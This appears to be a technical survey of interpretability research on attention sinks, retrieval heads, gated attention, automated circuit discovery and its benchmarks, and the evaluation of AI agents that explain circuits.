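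The score is based on attention, which doesn't by itself prove that a head matters, so the team tested this by disabling heads. Disabling the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model below 50 on the needle test, while disabling random heads did much less harm. In one case the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the damaged model's answer was the Golden Gate Bridge. When models made up an answer, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as the sink hypothesis would suggest for heads that had found nothing to copy.

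Wu and colleagues suggested that methods for compressing the cache should take these heads into account. They didn't build such a method themselves.

### Choosing heads by pattern or by optimisation

DuoAttention, from a team led by Guangxuan Xiao, who also led StreamingLLM, keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and only the sinks and recent tokens for every other head. It uses an optimiser to identify the retrieval heads. The natural rule would be to profile attention patterns and pick the heads that attend to distant tokens, but Xiao, Tang and colleagues argue that this ignores the stored values and the effect of the compression on the model's output.

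Each head $i$ gets a number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the two kinds of attention:

$$\text{attn}_i = \alpha_i \cdot \text{full}_i + (1 - \alpha_i) \cdot \text{streaming}_i.$$

All the numbers start at 1 and the model's weights stay fixed. The optimiser then minimises

$$\|H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{mixed}}\|^2 + 0.05 \sum_i |\alpha_i|,$$

where the $H$ are the model's final activations with the full and mixed attention. The first term keeps the output unchanged and the second pushes each head towards the small cache. The training texts contain ten hidden passkeys of 32 words each, and the first term counts only the tokens where the model has to repeat them. After 2,000 steps, which take several hours on eight graphics cards, the heads with the highest $\alpha$ keep the full cache.

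In the cleanest comparison, the team ran the optimiser and attention profiling on the same passkey data and tested the heads each selected on Mistral-7B. They report that optimisation did significantly better, but show the result only as a graph. They give numbers for a comparison with FastGen, a complete method that relies on profiling, on tasks from LongBench, a long-text benchmark. The averages below for the full cache and StreamingLLM cover the same tasks.

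| Method | Llama-3-8B, half the cache, 16 tasks | Llama-2-7B, a quarter of the cache, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 39.5 | 36.0 |
| DuoAttention (heads chosen by optimisation) | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| FastGen (heads profiled by attention pattern) | 32.8 | 19.0 |
| StreamingLLM (small cache for every head) | 31.0 | 21.2 |

FastGen recovers 0.20 of the gap between StreamingLLM and DuoAttention on the larger set and −0.19 on the smaller. These figures overstate what the tables can prove about choosing heads, because FastGen also discards tokens differently, its memory use varies with the input, and the DuoAttention team had to rebuild it from community code. However, FastGen had slightly more memory than DuoAttention on average. It also scored higher on a few individual tasks, including 93.1 against 87.0 on finding an English passage.

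Nobody in this comparison used Wu and colleagues' copying score, so it may be a better guide than FastGen's profiles. But their count of retrieval heads was a poor guide to how much cache a model needs. They found that about 5% of heads were retrieval heads, while DuoAttention kept the full cache for a quarter of the heads in Llama-2-7B and half in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each stored key and value, so the whole group must keep everything if one of its heads is important. If 5% of heads mattered and were scattered at random, $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, of the groups would contain one, which is still far from half. DuoAttention's definition is also broader, because it counts any head that noticeably changes the output when restricted, whether or not the head copies words.

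The optimiser also depended on the theory. It chose worse heads when trained to predict all tokens of natural text instead of only hidden passkeys, because most words in ordinary text can be guessed from nearby ones. It also did worse when the small cache held only initial tokens or only recent ones. DuoAttention is therefore a hybrid in which the two mechanisms define the options and the training task, and optimisation assigns each head to one of the options. In models where each head has its own keys and values, it cut memory by a factor of up to 2.55 and made decoding up to 2.18 times faster. In models where heads share keys and values, those factors were up to 1.67 and 1.50.

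Both ways of finding heads remain in use. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) starts from the copying score to try to improve long-context models. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applies DuoAttention's optimisation to small models with 12 sets of keys and values, few enough that each could also have been tested separately.

### A gate found by trying variants

StreamingLLM accommodates sinks in finished models. Preventing them means changing the architecture, and the best-known way of doing so came out of a broad comparison. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, wanted to know what gates contribute to attention. A gate multiplies a vector $Y$ by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's activation $X$:

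$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta).$$

"Gated Attention for Large Language Models" started from the observation that an existing design kept most of its advantage when reduced to little more than a gate. The paper therefore compared more than 30 variants, which differed in the gate's formula, which of five points in the attention layer it was placed at, and whether heads shared it. Most of the comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. A separate gate for each head, applied to the head's output, worked best. It lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Using as many parameters for extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

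The paper presents its explanations after these results. One is that without a gate, two consecutive linear steps could be merged into one, so anything non-linear between them should help by making the model more expressive. This explains why gates placed after both steps failed. It also fits another experiment, in which just normalising each head's output gave a perplexity of 5.847, two-thirds of the gain from gating.

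The other explanation is that a gate lets a head contribute nothing, so the head no longer needs a sink. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The team then varied the gate to see which of its properties mattered.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, on its output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
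| On the values instead of the output | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Independent of the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Unable to close below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, as the explanation predicts. But the shared gate achieves 85% of the perplexity gain while 30% of attention still goes to the first token, so removing the sink can't be the main reason that gates improve prediction on ordinary text. It may matter more for long inputs. Before the team extended the models' context, the gated and ungated models scored nearly the same on a retrieval benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the extension to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues say that they have no rigorous theory of why this happens.

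So search found the best design and theory explained part of it afterwards, but theory had already led to a similar design. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues put gates into smaller text and image models to help heads "do nothing", because extreme activations made those models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues name this as the closest earlier work. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes both designs as motivated by findings about sinks and related oddities, which fits the 2023 paper better than the 2025 one. The large comparison added evidence that gates also make big models better and more stable in training. The NeurIPS committee that gave the 2025 paper a best paper award remarked that such work requires computing on an industrial scale. StreamingLLM, by contrast, required no training.

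Later experiments tested the explanation further. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates remove sinks only if they respond to the current activation, while those that depend only on a token's identity or position leave sinks in place. The paper concludes that sinks act as an improvised gate, which becomes unnecessary once the model has a real one. In November 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* proposed an answer to the open question of how the gate suppresses the sink without shrinking everything else.

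### What model developers have adopted

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use a modified version of Miller's proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator, according to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026). Each head instead adds $e^b$, where $b$ is learned. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller and the StreamingLLM paper.

This turns out to be a kind of gate, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves. Writing $Z$ for the ordinary denominator $\sum_k e^{s_k}$,

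$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z + e^b} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z} \cdot \frac{Z}{Z + e^b} = w_j \cdot \sigma(\log Z - b).$$

In the four-token example, setting $b = 5$ after deleting the first token multiplies the output by 0.031, which brings it from 3.15 back to 0.10. Because it scales down the output in this way, the theory-derived remedy is a restricted version of the gate selected through empirical search. It closes when no stored token scores highly, while Qiu and colleagues' gate can also learn to close under other conditions.

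Xiaomi adopted the learned $b$ for MiMo-V2-Flash, in which 39 of 48 layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens. The first token soon falls outside that window, so the sink hypothesis predicts that those layers need a substitute. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which a 32-billion-parameter model with short windows and no learned $b$ scored 54.9 on MMLU, against 57.3 for a model with full attention in every layer. Adding $b$ raised the score to 58.3 but made no difference on a set of school mathematics problems. Xiaomi's team presents the choice as empirical and calls the theory unsettled.

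Adding a number to the softmax denominator may be an incomplete remedy for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that gpt-oss still has very large activations at the first token despite this change, and suggests that the model uses them to add a constant to its output, which a number in the denominator can't do.

Members of Alibaba's Qwen team led the gating study, and the team put the gate into Qwen3-Next. In the later Qwen3.5-27B, every fourth of the 64 layers uses gated attention, according to Qwen's model card, and the others use a kind that needs less compute and whose memory doesn't grow with the context. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has a similar mixture, with gates in the 24 of its 93 layers that use global attention. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and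 Uddin (2026) point out that nobody had published measurements of sinks at the million-token length that Kimi K3 advertises. In their own models, which had only about a million parameters, gating didn't reproduce the published drop in sinks, and the size of the sink changed independently of how evenly the model recalled its context. Results from models that small are weak evidence about Kimi K3, but the second result is a reason to measure recall directly instead of inferring it from the absence of a sink.

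Qiu and colleagues' paper presented the reduction in attention sinks as a consequence of gated attention, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) later adopted gated attention specifically to reduce sinks.

Some developers now train the model itself to compress the cache and select from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of each block of tokens into one entry, and a small learned scorer then picks which entries each new token can attend to. This method needs no prior list of retrieval heads, but the model must be trained with it, while StreamingLLM and DuoAttention work on existing models.

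## Finding circuits by hand, by exhaustive testing and by optimisation

DuoAttention's optimiser sorted attention heads into two groups to save memory, whereas circuit research tries to explain how a model performs a task. That requires finding the components involved and working out what each one does. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate goals in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. An explanation has to make sense to a person, while a list of locations can be useful for editing a model even if nobody understands the components. Search can replace theory much more easily when the goal is to find components than when it is to explain them.

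### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences like this, it gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time.

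A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The team's circuit carries out these steps with three main groups of heads. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

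The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to a chosen recipient. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They measured the logit difference, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. Three late heads strongly favoured "Mary" over "John", and the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

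They then looked for what directs the name movers' attention and found four S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John". By repeating the process, they found the duplicate-token heads and two supporting groups of heads.

Two further groups of heads were surprises. Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup heads took over the copying when the team disabled all the name movers, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. Including the backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

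The team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a much smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so the team added a harder test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage. The damage was similar when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. However, a greedy search exposed gaps that the team's own hypotheses didn't suggest. It found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

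The explanation also led to the prediction that, if the model relies on spotting duplicates, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong preferences rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When they repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The team admits that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

### Testing every connection

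Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They treated a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each edge connects one component's output to a later component's input, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. It then measures the KL divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph, ACDC permanently deletes edge $e$ when

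$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

One test task was Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, which covered all five types of component in the hand-built circuit. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

For a broader comparison, Conmy and colleagues treated the hand-built circuits as correct and used AUC to measure how well each method separated those circuits' edges from the model's other edges. In the Docstring task, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

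| Task and measure guiding the method | ACDC | Learned mask | Gradient ranking of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than, KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect object, task's own measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than, task's own measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
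| Docstring, task's own measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

ACDC did best with KL divergence, but with the task's own measure it fell below chance on Greater-Than. It also missed the negative name movers when guided by the logit difference, because deleting a head that opposes the right answer raises the logit difference and so counts as an improvement. With KL divergence, it recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. The AUCs are approximate, because hand-built circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones.

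### Estimating all the effects at once

ACDC needs a new run of the model for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with a first-order estimate. Let $L$ be the task measure, and let an edge carry $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one. Patching the edge should then change $L$ by about

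$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge using activations from two forward passes and gradients from one backward pass. It then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

Le Cun and colleagues derived their pruning scores from the same kind of expansion, but without the first-order term. EAP uses only that term, so it can't use KL divergence as its measure. The intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient there is also zero.

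EAP had the highest AUC on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP's success was surprising because its estimates of the edges' effects were poor. On Docstring, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Evidently a method can rank edges well enough without estimating their effects accurately. A hybrid method, which ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, worked better still on Docstring.

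EAP's estimate fails badly when the measure is flat near the clean activation. Suppose $L$ rises one for one with an edge's activation until the activation reaches 2, then stays level. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers $L$ by 2. But the slope at 4 is zero, so it estimates no effect.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at $m$ points on the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one:

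$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right|_{e_{\text{corr}} + \frac{k}{m}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{corr}})}.$$

With five points, the example has slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The estimate becomes −4 × 0.4 = −1.6, close to the true −2. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced this refinement to circuit discovery as EAP-IG. In its main version, the points lie between the two prompts' input embeddings, so one series of passes is enough for all the edges. A variant that moves each layer's activations separately takes more compute.

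The table below shows the estimated compute for one batch of prompts and 32,000 edges. The estimates count a backward pass as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, and assume five points for integrated gradients.

| Method | Work | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every possible circuit | One pass for each subset of edges | $2^{32{,}000}$ |
| ACDC | One pass per edge, at most | 32,000 |
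| Learned mask, 300 updates | 300 forward and 300 backward | 900 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 5 × 12 forward and backward, plus 2 | 182 |
| EAP-IG, on inputs | 5 forward and 5 backward, plus 2 | 17 |
| EAP | 2 forward and 1 backward | 4 |

If a pass takes a tenth of a second, ACDC needs up to 53 minutes and EAP less than half a second. ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Quadratic growth is still a serious problem for large models. Llama-3.1-8B has about seven times as many heads as GPT-2 small, so it has roughly 50 times as many edges, and each pass takes longer.

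### Learning which edges to keep

Mask optimisation gives every edge a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two signals accordingly:

$$\tilde{e} = m_e\, e_{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_e)\, e_{\text{corr}}.$$

Gradient descent then minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_e m_e$, and rounding the $m_e$ values gives a circuit. The objective closely resembles DuoAttention's.

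The optimiser improves on EAP by evaluating edges together. If either of two heads is enough to do the same job, patching one alone has no effect, so a method that scores edges separately may discard both. A mask has to keep at least one, but it may drop the other because the penalty discourages redundant edges. It can therefore miss redundancy like that of the backup heads Wang and colleagues found.

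*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied mask optimisation to a model with 13 billion parameters, using 32 high-end graphics cards. The paper reports that EAP is faster on small datasets, and that heavily pruned circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, which makes them hard to interpret fully.

### Hand-built and automatic circuits at equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare people and algorithms most directly, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They made each automatic method produce circuits with the same number of edges as the hand-built one, which has 963 for the indirect-object task. They then ran the circuits on new prompts, replacing all signals from outside the circuit with those from other prompts. The score is the share of answers that match the intact model's, except on Greater-Than, where it is the share of correct answers.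 In the Acronyms task, GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym.

| Task | Hand-built | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

People did best on two tasks, algorithms did best on Docstring, and Greater-Than was a tie. Each task had only 100 test prompts, so differences of about a point mean little. The automatic scores are averages over up to 30 circuits, and a careful user could pick one that scores above the average, but the algorithms also took the circuit size from the human analysis. Mask training was limited to 300 updates and 30 minutes per run, and more training might have improved its result on Acronyms.

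EAP-IG came within a point of the hand-built circuit on three of the four tasks, without anyone having to form a hypothesis about what any head does. This counts against the view that people need to understand a mechanism to locate it. EAP-IG and ACDC each did better on two tasks, but EAP-IG takes far less compute, which favours derived estimates over exhaustive testing.

However, high agreement with the model doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small models with known circuits that other researchers had built in. EAP-IG's circuits scored as well as or better than the true circuits on all ten. Evidently, a method that optimises for behaviour can match the real mechanism's score with a different set of edges.

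Overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee good performance either. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built indirect-object circuit recovered none of the model's performance. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than recovered 51%. In another task, EAP's circuit missed a single crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP block, and did much worse than a circuit that overlapped heavily with it.

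### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most of these comparisons involve one small model and a few well-studied tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), covers more models and tasks. Its circuit track includes the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, plus a small model with a known circuit. Entrants submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set, which reduces the temptation to tune on the test data.

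The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component replaced. It has the same form as the recovered share. Mueller and colleagues compute it for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and then summarise the curve in two ways:

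$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when they imitate the model perfectly. If every circuit had $f = 1.3$, the CPR would be 1.3, compared with 1 for a perfect copy, but the CMD would be 0.3. Dropping the negative name movers could produce such a result, so CPR is better suited to finding helpful components, and CMD to explaining everything the model does.

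The table gives some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. The last column is the AUC for finding the edges of the known circuit, where higher is better.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Hard ARC, Llama | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.28 |
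| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, on inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG on inputs did best on average across both summaries. Its layer-by-layer version, plain EAP and the learned mask were close behind, but the mask needed too much memory to run on the larger models.

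Exact patching did worse than the attribution methods on Qwen, even though it measures the effects that they only estimate. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is so slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many, a problem that measuring single edges more precisely can't fix.

Of the methods here, information flow routes come closest to a pure heuristic. The method keeps an edge if the vector that one component sends closely resembles the vector that the next one receives, on the theory that the first must have written it. Without making any interventions, it usually beat random edges but did clearly worse than attribution. EAP also relies on little theory, assuming only that effects are roughly linear and can be scored one edge at a time, but it estimates the causal effect itself rather than the similarity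 between vectors.

### Locating variables

In the benchmark's second track, researchers start from an explanation and look for its parts in the model. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model adds numbers by carrying the one, and that a certain activation stores the carry. She runs the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and replaces that activation with its value from 30 + 47, which has none. If she is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the expected answer.

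Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where to make the swap. It looks for a few perpendicular directions of unit length, the columns of a matrix $Q$, and exchanges only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + QQ^\top (h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ until the swaps produce the answers the explanation predicts. This is a hybrid method, because the variable comes from theory but the directions are found by search. In the alternatives, an optimiser selects from a fixed list of either neurons (the individual numbers in the activation) or SAE latents. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are average scores across layers, in percent.

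| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice | Gemma-2-2B | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, easy ARC | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2-2B | 57 | 50 | 48 | 49 |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| Carried one | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
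| Carried one | Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |

DAS performed best in most cases, and SAE latents were generally no better than neurons. This matches the steering results, in which directions fitted to a task beat entries from a ready-made dictionary. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method that can fit its directions to the variable. The poor showing of SAE latents against neurons is harder to explain this way, because neurons need no training.

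A failed optimisation doesn't establish whether the theory is wrong. In the search for the carried one, Gemma's results were no better than chance. This could mean that the model doesn't carry the one at all, or that it stores the carry in a form that no set of directions can isolate.

### The shared task and the 2026 methods

In late 2025 a workshop invited researchers to beat the benchmark's baselines. The best entries mostly combined or cleaned up existing scores (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

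Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Compared with EAP-IG on inputs, this raised CPR on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does, so it doesn't show that they imitate the model accurately.

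*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the edge scores on many resamples of the training data, dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, and used an optimiser to assemble the circuit. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.01 or 0.02 on several tasks, but 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The organisers found no clear winner because the best method depended on the measure.

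Another team extended DAS with a non-linear function. On Llama, this raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, although the simpler of the two versions gained nothing on the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. The gains therefore need controls before they count as discoveries.

EAP-IG is still the leading method. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit released in July, recommends it as the default. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of answer tokens performs about as well as EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement for the gradients used in the benchmark's two best attribution methods.

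### When the score depends on the test

All these rankings rely on faithfulness scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores change a great deal with seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest of the model. They argue that these choices partly define the task. For instance, if the corrupted prompt has a random name in place of "Mary", the circuit only has to prefer "Mary" to that name, rather than produce "Mary" from scratch.

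Mueller and colleagues accept this point and fix the corrupted version of every prompt so that all methods get the same task. They also separate CPR from CMD because researchers had been using one word for two goals. These steps make the comparison fair, but they can't establish that the test is the right one.

Geng and colleagues make a stronger objection, that the worse of two circuits can get the better score even when both are available and the same size. They took pairs of circuits found by the same method and scored them by KL divergence on one set of prompts. On a second set, they checked which circuit agreed more often with the intact model. In the four tasks with hand-built circuits, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the intact model in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When they set the outside signals to zero instead of taking them from other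 prompts, the figure rose to between 38% and 44%.

They blame the replaced signals, which force the circuit to work with inputs it would not normally receive. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. The search had up to 50 tries per pair, so it also matters how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking.

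Most of the mistakes were small. When signals were replaced with ones from other prompts, the preferred circuit was on average one or two points worse, which is one or two prompts in a hundred, so sampling noise probably explains some of the reversals. Across all the ways of replacing signals, three different scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and that circuit was worse by five points or more in only 144 of them. The check is also not independent of the problem, because it too runs circuits with replaced signals. Faithfulness measured with realistic signals therefore seems good enough to tell strong methods from weak ones, but not to choose between two circuits with similar scores. Scores measured by replacing signals with zeros deserve much less trust.

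### AI agents that explain circuits

None of these algorithms explains what the parts of a circuit do. Conmy and colleagues left that step to people, and AI agents have begun to take it over. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six circuits that researchers had already explained. The agent, based on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, proposed several hypotheses for each component, chose experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses after seeing the results. It ran about 14 experiments per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

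The agent did fairly well but seldom matched the published account completely. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed batch of results and answered once, did about as well. Taken at face value, this suggests that designing experiments adds nothing.

The team found that agreement with published explanations is a poor measure of success. When they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the groups of heads and many of the individual heads from memory. The problem was easy to miss because Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions avoided the original terms. For some other circuits, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

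The researchers tested whether Claude was using the evidence at all by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect-object circuit dropped substantially once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so memorisation can't fully explain Claude's performance. Below that level accuracy changed little, either because Claude was relying on memorised knowledge or because the pattern was still detectable despite the noise. A newer model would probably analyse circuits better, but it would also have been trained on more of the literature.

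The published explanations can be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of heads without relying on a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than between them. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. In four of the five circuits they tested, groupings that scored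 higher tended to agree better with the published ones.

The swap test can show that two heads do the same job, but not what that job is. Adding the extra sentence about Mary is a better example of how to test an explanation, because the expected error followed from the roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads, and the model might not have made that error. An agent could likewise be required to predict how the model will behave on new prompts before anyone runs them.

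## Interpretability tools against reading the transcript in predicting behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding to include the ability to predict what a model will do. If an interpretability tool provides that kind of understanding, someone using the tool should predict the model's answers to new prompts better than someone who has only seen its earlier answers.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models' explanations of their own answers. They measured counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation lets readers predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then denied that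 pork belly would be hard to find. On yes-or-no tasks, readers' inferences from such explanations matched the models' answers only about 80% of the time.

A predictor may do well without any explanation, so the test needs a control. In the form set out by *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor $P$ sees an input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a new input $x'$. It guesses the new answer once without the explanation $e$ and once with it:

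$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x').$$

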